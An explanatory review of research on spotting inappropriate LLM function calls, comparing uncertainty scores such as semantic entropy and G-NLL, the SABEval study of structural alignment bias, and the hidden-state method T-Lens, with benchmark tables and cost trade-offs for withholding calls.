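Semantic entropy might simply have needed better settings. Ye and colleagues therefore varied the temperature and the number of samples, always with parsed grouping.

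| Setting | Simple requests | Simple + irrelevance | All answerable | All + irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, 10 samples | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Temperature 1.5, 10 samples | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Temperature 1, 30 samples | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| G-NLL, for comparison | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

On answerable requests, a temperature of 1.5 lets semantic entropy match or slightly exceed G-NLL, but it hardly helps when the mixture includes irrelevance cases. By the weighted average above, an unchanged 0.75 despite a gain on ordinary errors means that the higher temperature did nothing for the inappropriate calls and may have made them slightly harder to spot. Tripling the number of samples helps a little in both situations, but it triples the compute, and the gains stop at about 30 samples.

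The researchers attribute the general weakness of sampling to how models write function calls. The list of functions and the required format leave little room for choice, so the model is nearly certain of most tokens. The average token probability was 0.97 on the answerable requests, compared with 0.71 when the same models answered ordinary questions from Natural Questions, a standard factual dataset. Ten sampled function calls formed 3.4 groups on average, compared with 6.4 for ten answers to ordinary questions.

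In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5 7B had to look up historical events in France and the market value of two sculptures by Rodin. The function for sculptures takes only a title and an artist, but the model added `year=1882` to its last call, which made the answer wrong. Fewer than five tokens in the answer showed noticeable uncertainty, and `year` was among them. But `year` was still far more likely than any other token at that point, so all ten samples repeated the mistake. The samples differed only in details such as the style of quotation marks, so grouping them by meaning gave a semantic entropy of zero. G-NLL still reflected the lower probability of `year`.

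The same can happen in an irrelevance case. If a model has a 3 percent chance of declining, ten samples will usually all be calls, and semantic entropy is zero if those calls agree. The chance of declining still adds 0.03 to G-NLL, which is enough to rank the bad call as more uncertain than the good calls if they have lower scores.

Ye and colleagues measured token probabilities only on answerable requests, so applying the explanation to inappropriate calls is an inference. The results for predictive entropy offer some support for the explanation. This score averages the token probabilities of the same ten samples and ignores whether the samples agree. It is among the weaker scores on simple requests, at 0.72, but with irrelevance cases it reaches 0.79, higher than both versions of semantic entropy. The probabilities evidently contain information about inappropriate calls that a count of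 disagreements does not capture.

The explanation does not account for why a higher temperature helps with one kind of bad call and not the other. Perhaps good calls begin to vary as much as inappropriate ones, but Ye and colleagues do not investigate this.

The way samples are grouped has a fairly small effect, with one exception. The exception is the original form of semantic entropy, which uses a second language model to judge whether one answer implies another. For Qwen2.5 7B on all answerable requests, it had an AUROC of only 0.60, against 0.75 for plain text matching, because the judging model was built to compare sentences. Measured by the median gap, parsed grouping did better than text matching on nine of the ten test sets. It did marginally worse on the tenth, which combines simple requests with irrelevance cases.

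### Counting only the tokens that decide something

The variant of G-NLL restricted to meaningful tokens is meant to ignore uncertainty about syntax. Most of the models in the test write their calls as a Python list, so a call begins with an opening square bracket, while a reply that declines to make one begins with an ordinary word. The first token therefore determines whether the model makes a call, and the variant always includes it.

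The variant then counts only the first token of each function name, because once a model has written `get_s`, for example, the list of available functions largely determines the rest. The variant also counts commas and closing brackets where they determine whether another parameter or another call follows.

When an irrelevance case offers only one function, the model has almost no choice of function name once it has written the bracket. If it is unsure whether the function applies, much of that uncertainty should appear at the first token. Uncertainty is also likely to appear in parameter values, at least when the model has to invent one, such as a person's weight for a question about a triangle.

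A short set of rules selects the meaningful tokens without using the correct answer. Ministral writes its calls in a different format, so it needs its own rules. Ye and colleagues wrote the rules by hand and also had GPT-5.2 write them from ten example outputs per format. The two versions selected nearly the same tokens, a little over half of the total, and their AUROCs differed by 0.001 on average.

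The benefit is small. Mean AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.82 on simple requests with irrelevance cases, and from 0.78 to 0.80 on all requests with irrelevance cases. In the paired tests, the median gains are 0.007 and 0.005, and neither is significant. On the eight answerable sets, the median change is negative in four, positive in two and practically zero in two.

Dropping the syntax tokens improves calibration more clearly. The probability the model assigns to a whole call tends to be lower than the chance that the call is right, and dropping those tokens raises that probability. On all answerable requests, a smoothed measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.147 to 0.091. The score is therefore easier to read as a probability, but a developer who only needs a threshold gains almost nothing.

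### What withholding costs

Ye and colleagues use this variant to show what a system gains by withholding its most uncertain calls. On simple requests mixed with irrelevance cases, 75 percent of the proposed calls are good. Withholding the 30 percent with the highest uncertainty scores raises the accuracy of the remaining calls to about 85 percent. The breakdown per 100 proposed calls is as follows.

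| | Good calls | Bad calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Executed | 59.5 | 10.5 | 70 |
| Withheld | 15.5 | 14.5 | 30 |

The check stops 14.5 of 25 bad calls (58 percent) and blocks 15.5 of 75 good ones (21 percent). Withholding calls at random would stop 30 percent of each. Across all tasks combined, accuracy rises from about 80 to 90 percent, which by the same arithmetic means the check stops 65 percent of bad calls and 21 percent of good ones. The paper reports these accuracies as approximate averages over the models, so the shares are approximate too.

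In the first mixture, the check blocks about as many good calls as bad ones. It is worth using if executing a bad call does more harm than blocking a good one, which is surely true of cancelling orders and probably false of looking up the weather. If a person reviews the blocked calls, they will find a real problem in about half of them.

Those proportions depend heavily on the mixture, in which a quarter of all calls are bad. If only 5 in 100 calls in the shop's system were bad, and the check still stopped 58 percent of them and blocked 21 percent of good ones, it would stop about 3 bad calls and block about 20 good ones. A bad call would have to do nearly seven times as much harm as a blocked good one to justify the check.

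A stricter threshold does not remove the problem either. Even if the system executes only the 10 percent of calls with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy is about 95 percent in the mixtures with irrelevance cases, compared with about 98 percent on simple requests alone. Some bad calls are among those the model writes with the most confidence, so no threshold on this score will separate them from the good ones.

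The comparison between semantic entropy and plain G-NLL also depends on the measure. If the system withholds at most 30 percent of calls, semantic entropy with parsed grouping achieves a larger share of the possible error reduction than G-NLL on every answerable test set (0.43 against 0.40 on all answerable requests). When irrelevance cases are added to the simple requests, G-NLL achieves more than semantic entropy (0.59 against 0.52), and the variant with meaningful tokens achieves more than both (0.61).

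### Larger models and longer tasks

The test covers small and medium-sized models. Ye and colleagues note that most of the top models on BFCL do not reveal token probabilities, and that those with open weights were too large to run on the team's hardware. They consider the results most relevant to function calling on phones and other devices, where models have to be small. A larger model would probably make fewer inappropriate calls, but this test cannot show whether the inappropriate calls it still made would show any sign of uncertainty.

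The comparison between one answer and ten also covers only a few kinds of score. Apart from P(True) and self-consistency, all the scores in the test that use samples are forms of entropy. The researchers did not test scores that measure how similar the samples are to one another, scores that combine similarity with probability, or scores computed from the model's hidden states. They suggest that these methods could behave differently, because so little of the uncertainty shows in the text.

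Every request in the test is a single turn with all functions listed up front. Ye and colleagues expect G-NLL's advantage to carry over to longer tasks, because the rigid format that concentrates uncertainty in a few tokens stays the same. A later experiment in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. Bouchard and Chauhan had five models work through 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL and tried to predict which tasks would succeed. They used sequence probability, which ranks single answers exactly as G-NLL does, and combined the values from each turn in several ways. AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.69, depending on the model and the method of combination.

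P(True) was among the weakest scores in the single-turn test but reached 0.75 to 0.85 in Bouchard and Chauhan's test. Agreement between repeated runs of the whole task reached about 0.71 to 0.77 for four of the five models. Bouchard and Chauhan predict whether an entire task succeeds, so their figures provide little evidence about inappropriate calls in particular, but they do suggest that G-NLL's lead is limited to single calls.

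### When the provider hides token probabilities

Developers need token probabilities to use G-NLL, and they often cannot get them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only a minority of companies' model APIs return them, 23 percent in one count. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message developers can expect for GPT-5 series models, which states that reasoning models do not support the feature.

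Discrete semantic entropy and self-consistency, two of the scores that Ye and colleagues tested, need only the text of the ten samples. On simple requests with irrelevance cases, both reach an AUROC of 0.76 with exact text matching, but drop to 0.74 and 0.73 with parsed grouping. A developer without access to probabilities therefore gets an AUROC about 0.05 lower than with G-NLL and has to generate ten more answers.

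The loss is smaller if the aim is only to withhold the worst calls. When the system withholds up to 30 percent of calls, discrete semantic entropy with text matching achieves 0.55 of the possible error reduction in this mixture, close to G-NLL's 0.59. Across the full range of thresholds it does far worse, scoring 0.51 to G-NLL's 0.33 on a scale where 0 is the best possible ordering and 1 is random. This would be expected if many calls tie at zero entropy, because the score can pick out calls on which the samples disagree but cannot rank the rest.

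The model can also state its confidence as a number, which requires one extra answer but no token probabilities. Ye and colleagues did not test this. In the multi-turn experiment by Bouchard and Chauhan, stated confidence reached an AUROC of at least 0.75 for three of the five models on BFCL tasks.

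## How SABEval shows why models call tools that do not serve the request

When the shop's customer asks when order 4182 will arrive, the only available function, `cancel_order`, can't be used to find out, but it takes an order number and the customer has given one. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, found that models are far more likely to call a tool that doesn't serve the request when details in the request fit the tool's parameters like this. They call this tendency structural alignment bias and built a dataset, SABEval, to measure it.

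In SABEval's main example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only available tool checks whether Nintendo Switch games are on sale. It needs a game title and a region, and the request includes both, so the model can write a well-formed call even though the result won't answer the user's question.

Such a call can cost the user money. In an example from *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), a user tells an agent to "request $30", and the agent proposes a call to `money_transfer`, which would send money instead. Both operations involve an amount and another person, so the same details fit either one.

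### What counts as a match

A request and a tool are structurally aligned if the details in the request pair off one to one with the tool's parameters. Every detail must have a parameter that can validly take it, and every parameter must receive a detail. With A for the set of details and P for the set of parameters, Liu and colleagues write this as an indicator:

b = 1 if a one-to-one pairing between A and P exists, and b = 0 otherwise

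Under this definition, b does not depend on what the tool does. The PlayStation request has b = 1 with the Switch tool. BFCL's triangle question has b = 0 with the body mass index function, because the function has no parameter for the triangle's base and the question gives no value for the required weight.

When a test pairs requests with randomly chosen tools, the tool has the wrong purpose and its parameters almost never fit. If the model declines, it may have noticed either problem. SABEval keeps the parameters matched, so only the purpose is wrong.

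### How Liu and colleagues built the dataset

SABEval takes tools from BFCL and ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, and turns each into a template by replacing its specific subject with a placeholder. A tool that looks up basketball players becomes `find_<class>_athlete`, with the player's name as its parameter. Filling the placeholder with "basketball", "cricket" or "volleyball" produces tools that have identical parameters but cover different sports.

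GPT-4o then wrote at least five requests for each tool. Each request had to name the class, supply a value for every parameter and include no other details. The researchers paired each request with a sibling of the tool it was written for, such as a request about a cricketer with the volleyball tool, so the model never has a tool that fits. The 101 templates have one to four parameters each. With ten sibling pairings per template and five requests per pairing, there are 5,050 cases.

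The request and the tool both name their class, so the model has all the information it needs to decline. Some labels are debatable, though, because the list of sports includes both soccer and futsal, and a soccer database might well contain a futsal player. All the cases also involve the right operation on the wrong kind of thing. SABEval does not test how models handle the reverse, as in the shop's case, where `cancel_order` acts on the right order but does the wrong thing to it.

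### How often the models call

Liu and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode off, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had fine-tuned for function calling. All five models begin a call with a fixed marker, which is an opening square bracket in the two Llama-based models. The researchers counted a case as a call if this marker was the model's most likely next token. They also read the full outputs for the 5,050 cases and found none in which a model produced the marker and then called a nonexistent tool.

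Four more versions of the dataset add one, two, three or four parameters to each template, and matching details to the requests. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model made a call.

| Model | Random tool | Matching parameters | Four more matching parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 40.0 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 34.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04 | 41.9 | 90.4 |
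| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12 | 40.7 | 71.5 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00 | 10.5 | 40.0 |

Every call in the table is inappropriate. With four more matching parameters, Qwen3-14B declined to make the call in fewer than one case in ten, even though the mismatch in purpose was just as obvious.

However, the gap between the first two columns overstates the effect of matching parameters. A randomly chosen tool usually covers a different subject, while a sibling tool's subject is close to the request's, so some of the extra calls may be due to the similar subject.

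### Changing one parameter

A better test keeps the tool's subject the same but makes the tool no longer match the request. Starting with the version that had one added parameter, Liu and colleagues replaced a parameter with one the user had not mentioned, removed a parameter, or added one for which the user had given no value. For the Switch tool, they could replace the region with a choice of whether to include downloadable content. The table again gives the percentage of cases in which the model called the tool.

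| Model | Unchanged | One added | One removed | One replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.4 | 52.9 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.4 | 46.2 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4 | 50.2 | 35.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.2 | 55.4 | 41.5 | 34.5 |

Replacing a single tool parameter roughly halves the call rate in the Qwen models and cuts it by 83 percent in Watt-Tool-8B. The user's request and the tool's purpose stay the same, so this is good evidence that the match between the request and the tool's parameters causes many of the calls.

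But after the replacement, the Qwen models still call the tool in 23 to 35 percent of cases, over a hundred times as often as they call a random tool. The remaining parameters still match, and the subject is still close to that of the request. The experiment does not separate these two influences.

Removing a parameter has a surprisingly large effect, given that the model can still fill in all the remaining ones. Most of the drop probably comes from having fewer matches. Without the removed parameter, the tools have as many parameters as in the original dataset, where Qwen3-4B made a call in 40.0 percent of cases. The leftover detail in the request would then account only for the further drop to 33.8 percent. This comparison is rough because the two sets use different requests.

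Matching parameters also make the tool's wording more similar to the request, so textual similarity might explain the result. To check, Liu and colleagues moved details out of the parameters and into the description. For a request about hiking shoes for men with a foot condition, they removed the gender parameter from a tool that recommends sandals and changed its description to "male sandals". Moving four details this way raised a standard measure of similarity between tool and request from 52 to 63 on a 100-point scale. But the call rate fell in all five models, for example from 83 to 57 percent in Qwen3-8B, so similarity alone can't explain the bias.

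### Two competing pathways

Liu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an attention weight sets how much a head copies between two tokens. The researchers wanted to know which connections between tokens push the model towards calling a tool and which towards declining.

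They measured the balance between the two as a difference in log-probabilities:

m = ln P(call marker) − max ln P(refusal word)

The refusal words are those a model usually begins with when it declines, such as "I" or "None". The importance of a connection is the change in m when its attention weight is set to zero. A model has too many of these weights to test one at a time, so the researchers estimated each change by multiplying the weight by the slope of m with respect to it. This gives all the estimates in one forward and one backward pass through the model. They then added up the estimates for connections between whole stretches of text, such as the tool's definition and the user's request.

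Many connections matter whatever the tool, so the researchers compared pairs of cases to filter these out. To find the connections used to check the tool's purpose, they took cases where the model declined to make a call but made one once they swapped in the right tool. To find the connections used to match details to parameters, they took cases where the model made a wrong call but declined once they replaced one parameter. In each comparison they kept the connections whose importance differed most, 23 of them in Qwen3-8B.

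This produced two sets of connections, called the semantic pathway and the structural pathway. In Qwen3-8B, the semantic pathway is densest around the words of the user's request. The structural pathway runs mainly from the end of the prompt back to the instruction that specifies the call format. When the model makes a wrong call, the structural pathway is stronger and the semantic pathway weaker than when it declines. Adding matching parameters shifts the balance further toward the structural pathway.

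The pathways' names may overstate what they do. In every comparison, the model's decision changes along with the tool, so the method would also pick out connections that help carry out a decision already made elsewhere. A pathway that leads to the formatting instruction could be one of these. In the two Llama-based models, the structural pathway does not concentrate on that instruction.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the same decision in Qwen3-8B, using coding requests for which a tool was available. They found that the formatting instructions alone create a strong tendency to call. For neutrally worded requests, the average probability of the call marker was 1 to four digits when the prompt contained only those instructions, and less than one in a million without them. This supports the link that Liu and colleagues found between formatting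 instructions and calls in Qwen models.

However, attention seems to be the smaller part of the mechanism. In the four layers where most of the signal for a call builds up, Gong and colleagues traced 78 percent of it to the multilayer perceptrons, the model's other main component, which process each position separately. Liu and colleagues searched only attention. The two studies compare different prompts, so their results don't contradict each other, but two attention pathways are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

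### Strengthening one pathway and weakening the other

If the pathways influence the decision, changing their strength should change how often the model calls a tool. Liu and colleagues multiplied the attention weights in the semantic pathway by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5, and those in the structural pathway by a factor between 0.5 and 0.9. They chose the factors for each model on a separate set of cases to keep both wrong calls and missed calls low, then tested them on templates they had not used before. For comparison, they added the sentence "If none of the tools can be used, point it out" to the system prompt.

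The next table averages the call rate over the original dataset and its four extensions. The last column gives accuracy on ACEBench requests that need a single tool, before and after rescaling.

| Model | No change | Added sentence | Rescaled attention | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.8 | 54.4 | 21.3 | 65 → 63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3 | 45.4 | 7.6 | 71 → 67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1 | 44.7 | 11.8 | 68 → 68 |
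| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 57.5 | 58.2 | 6.6 | 90 → 89 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 23.7 | 22.8 | 6.4 | 84 → 83 |

Rescaling lowers the call rate by 45.6 percentage points on average, and the added sentence lowers it by 11.2. The second average understates the effect of prompting, because the standard prompts of ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B already contain almost the same sentence, so adding it again could hardly help. In the three Qwen models, whose standard prompt lacks the sentence, adding it lowers the rate by 18.6 points. That is still much less than rescaling achieves, but adding a sentence takes a developer almost no effort.

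Rescaling does little harm to ordinary tool use. Accuracy on single-tool requests falls by 1.6 points on average and does not rise in any model, while accuracy on requests that need several tools rises by 0.6 points. The main obstacle is that rescaling requires access to a model's internal computations, which commercial providers do not offer.

### Thinking, size and fine-tuning

The paper's appendices test whether more computation, a larger model or further training removes the bias. Thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, reduces errors but leaves many. On a smaller sample from the version with one added parameter, thinking mode lowered the call rate from 47.2 to 30.8 percent in Qwen3-8B and from 50.8 to 29.2 percent in Qwen3-14B.

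Larger size does not help among the four Qwen models. Qwen3-32B has the highest unchanged call rate, at 62.2 percent, and Qwen3-8B has the lowest.

Adding an example of a correct refusal to the prompt can increase unneeded tool calls. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B such an example with its tool definition and request, the call rate on the original dataset's test cases rose from 30 to 64 percent. With a plain description of the same example, the rate was 31 percent. The researchers suggest that the model responds to the extra structured text rather than to what the example shows.

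Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on SABEval's training cases gave the lowest call rates, 1.4 to 4.4 percent across the five versions, compared with 4.3 to 11.1 percent for rescaling. But SABEval contains no request that a model should answer with a call, and Liu and colleagues don't report the fine-tuned model's accuracy on ACEBench. The fine-tuned model could also be making fewer necessary calls, as happened when Kovalenko and Redchych trained on examples with stock refusals.

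### Are the wrong calls confident?

The call rate records only whether the call marker was the most likely next token, so a marker with a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one with 0.999. However, the first adds 0.67 to the uncertainty score G-NLL, while the second adds 0.001. If ten answers were sampled, about half would decline at 0.51, giving high semantic entropy, whereas all ten would almost certainly be calls at 0.999. SABEval therefore shows that wrong calls are frequent, but not that models make them confidently.

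The appendices report only how the marker's probability changes when the tool changes, so they do not settle the matter. Replacing one parameter lowered the probability by more than 5 percent of its original value in 70 to 77 percent of cases for Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, and in over 90 percent for the two Llama-based models. Adding a parameter did so in only 39 to 43 percent of cases for the same Qwen models. The probability may often have been so close to 1 that it barely moved, but the figures would look the same if it had risen from a low level.

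One extra sentence in the prompt changes many of the models' decisions, but a decision that is easy to flip need not look uncertain. In Gong and colleagues' full prompts, the call marker had an average probability of 0.85 for neutrally worded requests and 0.004 for requests with a verb such as "discuss". A small change of wording can evidently take the model from a probable call to near-certain refusal.

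*T-Lens* measures uncertainty more directly, though on BFCL rather than SABEval. It used the probability of the first answer token to separate inappropriate calls from necessary ones, and the AUROC was only 0.634. The models' confidence at that token was therefore not much lower for inappropriate calls than for necessary ones. However, more than half of the configurations generated reasoning first, so the decision to call a tool may already have been made by that token.

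The remaining tokens of a call could also reveal uncertainty, particularly where the model has to invent an argument. But in a SABEval case, the model can copy every argument from the request. If it assigns very high probability to copied arguments, then a close match both encourages inappropriate calls and makes them harder to detect with scores based on token probabilities. Liu and colleagues did not compute such scores, but their dataset is well suited to testing this. Every request has a sibling tool that does serve it, so a researcher could compare the probabilities of an appropriate and an inappropriate call for the same request.

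### What random pairs leave out

Qwen3-4B declines in 99.8 percent of random pairs but in only 60 percent of cases with matching parameters. An irrelevance score from random pairs therefore mostly measures whether a model can recognise a tool from an unrelated field. Random pairs are also nearly useless for testing uncertainty scores because they produce so few inappropriate calls. Qwen3-4B makes eight in 5,000 cases (0.16 percent), compared with about 2,000 when the parameters match.

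Liu and colleagues include BFCL among the benchmarks that typically rely on random pairing. Their objection to random pairing applies only partly to BFCL, because its irrelevance cases are clearly harder than their random pairs. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that top models called a tool in an average of 19.8 percent of BFCL's irrelevance cases, and that the rate reached 37.5 percent among open models. On Liu and colleagues' random pairs, no model called a tool more than 0.16 percent of the time. The two papers test different models, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

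In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, overlap between the tool and the request was behind every BFCL irrelevance error, which is consistent with the bias. But the paper doesn't count how often such overlap occurs when the models declined to call a tool, so it can't show how much the overlap raises the risk of an error.

SABEval's own rates do not predict errors in real use either, because the request in every one of its cases closely matches a function's parameters. The rate a developer will see depends on how common such cases are. If one irrelevance case in ten had matching parameters and the rest were like random pairs, Qwen3-4B would make an inappropriate call in about 4 percent of all irrelevance cases. If half had matching parameters, it would do so in 20 percent. The share of matching cases could be high for the shop's assistant. Its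 functions for cancelling, tracking and refunding orders all take an order number, so almost any order question it cannot answer will fit the parameters of one of its functions.

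## How T-Lens reads from hidden states whether a tool applies

A score that only measures uncertainty will miss inappropriate calls that the model makes confidently. In *T-Lens*, Malagnino, Liang and colleagues therefore argue that a check must also measure whether a tool applies. They look for both signals in the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. Their method, also called T-Lens, stopped 52 percent of inappropriate calls on BFCL while blocking 5 percent of necessary ones. G-NLL stopped 21 percent while blocking the same share of necessary calls.

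A model computes its token probabilities from its last hidden state, and those probabilities determine what its sampled answers mean. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) ranks hidden states as carrying the most information, followed by token probabilities and then the meanings of sampled answers. In the paper's example, a small Qwen model gives the same wrong answer to a maths question in every sample, so semantic entropy is low, yet the model's hidden state lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. The right direction is hard to find among thousands of dimensions.

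### Turning words into directions

T-Lens finds its directions with the Jacobian lens. *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) describes how this lens replaces all the layers above a chosen one with a single linear map, averaged over many contexts, and then lists the words that a hidden state makes more likely. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 14 onwards, although the prompt never names the country. Its readings are often noisy in early layers. T-Lens uses a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

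The lens also works in reverse and turns a word w into a direction:

g(w) = Jᵀ · diag(γ) · Wᵀ · e(w)

Here e(w) selects the word w from the vocabulary, W holds the vectors the model uses to score each word, γ is a fixed scaling applied before scoring, and J is the average effect that a small change at the chosen layer has on the final layer. Moving the hidden state slightly in the direction g(w) makes the model more likely to produce w, at that point or later.

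In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) used this to build directions for uncertainty. They took 61 words that express doubt and 348 that express certainty from published lists and sorted them into four categories: ambiguity ("unclear"), incompleteness ("unknown"), conflicting evidence ("contradictory") and general uncertainty ("doubtful"). For each category, they averaged the directions of the doubtful words and subtracted the average for the certain ones, which removes what the two groups share. They then adjusted the four resulting directions to be perpendicular, and these span what they call U-Space. The cone alignment score measures how far a hidden state points towards any combination of the four directions. The U-Lens score multiplies cone alignment by the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.

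U-Lens separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.711 on questions of fact, science and mathematics, slightly ahead of the best alternative at 0.696. When Braun and colleagues added the directions to a model's hidden states while it ran, its answers to simple questions became hesitant, which shows that the directions can influence what a model writes.

### Separating poor fit from uncertainty

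Malagnino and colleagues use the same method to contrast "irrelevant", "unrelated", "unsupported", "unavailable", "inappropriate" and "mismatch" with their opposites, such as "relevant" and "available". The difference between the two groups' averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction d that should represent "this tool does not fit the request".

A model that is merely unsure might lean towards some of these words too. The researchers therefore split d into three perpendicular parts:

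d = d_U + d_A + r

The uncertainty part, d_U, is the portion of d that lies within U-Space. To find the applicability part, d_A, T-Lens takes 429 pairs of opposite adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database, turns each pair into a direction, and removes the portion of that direction that lies within U-Space. A fitting procedure then chooses the ten pairs whose directions best reproduce what is left of d after subtracting d_U. The portion of d within those ten directions is d_A, and T-Lens discards the remainder, r.

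Because the parts are perpendicular and d has length 1, their squared lengths add up to 1. On average over nine models, uncertainty accounts for 33 percent of the squared length, applicability for 42 percent and the remainder for 25 percent. The fitting procedure selected "necessary/unnecessary" in all nine models and "compatible/incompatible" in eight, which supports reading d_A as applicability. It also selected "affected/unaffected" in all nine, for no obvious reason. The remainder mostly reflects the twelve starting words themselves, and when it is dropped, the share of bad calls stopped changes by only 0.4 percentage points.

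### From three numbers to a decision

For each proposed call, T-Lens computes three numbers:

- u, the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and d_U;
- a, the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and d_A;
- e, the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.

T-Lens takes the hidden state just before the answer begins, after any written reasoning, so u and a are fixed before the model names a function. The entropy is computed over the reasoning if there is any, and over the answer otherwise. It depends on the probabilities of all possible tokens at each step, whereas G-NLL uses only the probability of the token the model wrote.

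T-Lens then adds the three numbers on a common scale:

s = z(u) + z(a) + z(e)

Here z(x) is the number of standard deviations by which x exceeds its average over a set of necessary calibration calls. The weights are equal because choosing better ones would require examples of inappropriate calls.

The same calibration calls set the threshold. With 300 of them and a target of 5 percent, T-Lens places the threshold at the 16th highest score, so 15 calls lie above it. A new necessary call from the same population is equally likely to take any rank among the 301, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is 16/301, or 5.3 percent. This holds only approximately for T-Lens, because the calibration calls also determine the scale. A developer still has to know which calibration requests need a tool, although the paper describes the method as label-free.

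In one example of the check, Gemma 3 4B answers BFCL's triangle question by calling the body mass index function and passing the triangle's height as a person's height. Malagnino and colleagues compare this call with the necessary calls in the calibration set.

| Signal | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the hidden state (u) | 69th |
| Applicability (a) | 95th |
| Output entropy (e) | 89th |
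| Sum (s) | 95th, just above the threshold |

If each signal followed a bell curve, these percentiles would put the call about 0.5, 1.6 and 1.2 standard deviations above average, or 3.4 in total. Neither u nor e alone would have stopped the call, and U-Lens also lets it through. T-Lens blocks it only narrowly, and would have let the model compute a body mass index for a triangle if the threshold had been set to block 2.5 percent of necessary calls.

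### Results on BFCL

The main test covers 14 configurations of nine models: Qwen3 with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 3 with 1 to 27 billion. Some models appear twice because they received the functions in two formats. Eight configurations write out reasoning before they answer. The evaluation set contains 12,484 proposed calls on BFCL's curated and user-contributed requests, excluding requests that need several calls.

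For the comparison below, the researchers set each method's threshold so that it blocks exactly 5 percent of necessary calls. AUROC measures how well each method separates inappropriate calls from necessary ones.

| Method | Inappropriate calls stopped | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| T-Lens | 52.2% | 0.852 |
| P(True) | 37.2% | 0.820 |
| U-Lens | 36.5% | 0.810 |
| Output entropy | 34.9% | 0.800 |
| U-Space cone alignment | 25.7% | 0.726 |
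| Entropy of the first answer token | 23.0% | 0.665 |
| Average log-probability of the answer | 21.0% | 0.693 |
| G-NLL | 20.6% | 0.685 |
| Trained probe | 56.0% | not reported |

The probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states from calls labelled as necessary or inappropriate. T-Lens comes within 4 points of the probe without such labels. It also takes little compute, since it needs no further answer from the model, whereas P(True) needs one for every proposed call.

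The table leaves out two scores based on five extra samples. With a threshold meant to block 5 percent of necessary calls, semantic entropy stopped 20.6 percent of inappropriate calls and blocked 3.7 percent of necessary ones. The other score, the share of samples in which the model made no call, did better, stopping 26.5 percent of inappropriate calls and blocking 2.6 percent of necessary ones. T-Lens still outperforms every label-free method at every blocking rate from 1 to 10 percent.

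In practice, a developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the calls it will apply to. With thresholds chosen on the calibration set alone, T-Lens blocked 56.4 percent of inappropriate calls and 6.3 percent of necessary ones. It blocked only 3.6 percent of the calls that were correct in every detail, so many of the necessary calls it blocked would have failed anyway.

Results vary widely between models. With these thresholds, T-Lens stopped 76.3 percent of inappropriate calls in one Llama configuration but only 31.3 percent in one Qwen3-32B configuration, where output entropy alone stopped 13.4 percentage points more. Qwen3-32B is the largest model in the test, and its two directions correspond to unrelated words such as "uglify" and "semicolon". The word-based method evidently doesn't produce meaningful directions in every model.

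T-Lens can also identify which signals are unusually high in a withheld call. Of all the calls it withheld, 68 percent were inappropriate. The share was 76 percent when the applicability signal was unusually high, but 51 percent when only entropy, general uncertainty or conflicting evidence was. A team that has time to review some withheld calls should start with that last group, where about half would be necessary.

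### What each signal adds

Malagnino and colleagues also tested every combination of the three signals, again with 5 percent of necessary calls blocked. The table includes their results on two other benchmarks, RelyToolBench and MetaTool.

| Signals | BFCL | RelyToolBench | MetaTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (u) | 41.9% | 58.0% | 18.8% |
| Applicability (a) | 38.1% | 50.6% | 18.6% |
| Entropy (e) | 34.9% | 15.0% | 6.9% |
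| u + a | 45.9% | 58.1% | 18.6% |
| u + e | 47.8% | 43.1% | 11.8% |
| a + e | 45.5% | 48.2% | 13.9% |
| All three | 52.2% | 55.2% | 16.5% |

On BFCL, removing any one signal lowers performance by 4 to 7 points. On the other two benchmarks, entropy is close to useless. On MetaTool it stops 6.9 percent of inappropriate calls, compared with 5 percent for a check that withholds calls at random. The models there apparently write their inappropriate calls with little uncertainty, while the hidden states still indicate that something is wrong.

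The researchers conclude that applicability (a) is the signal that carries over to new benchmarks, because removing it from the full method lowers performance there more than removing u does. The table's evidence for this is weaker than that comparison suggests. On both benchmarks, u alone does at least as well as a alone, and adding a to u changes almost nothing. Removing a causes a large loss only when the sum still includes entropy, which hurts performance on these benchmarks.

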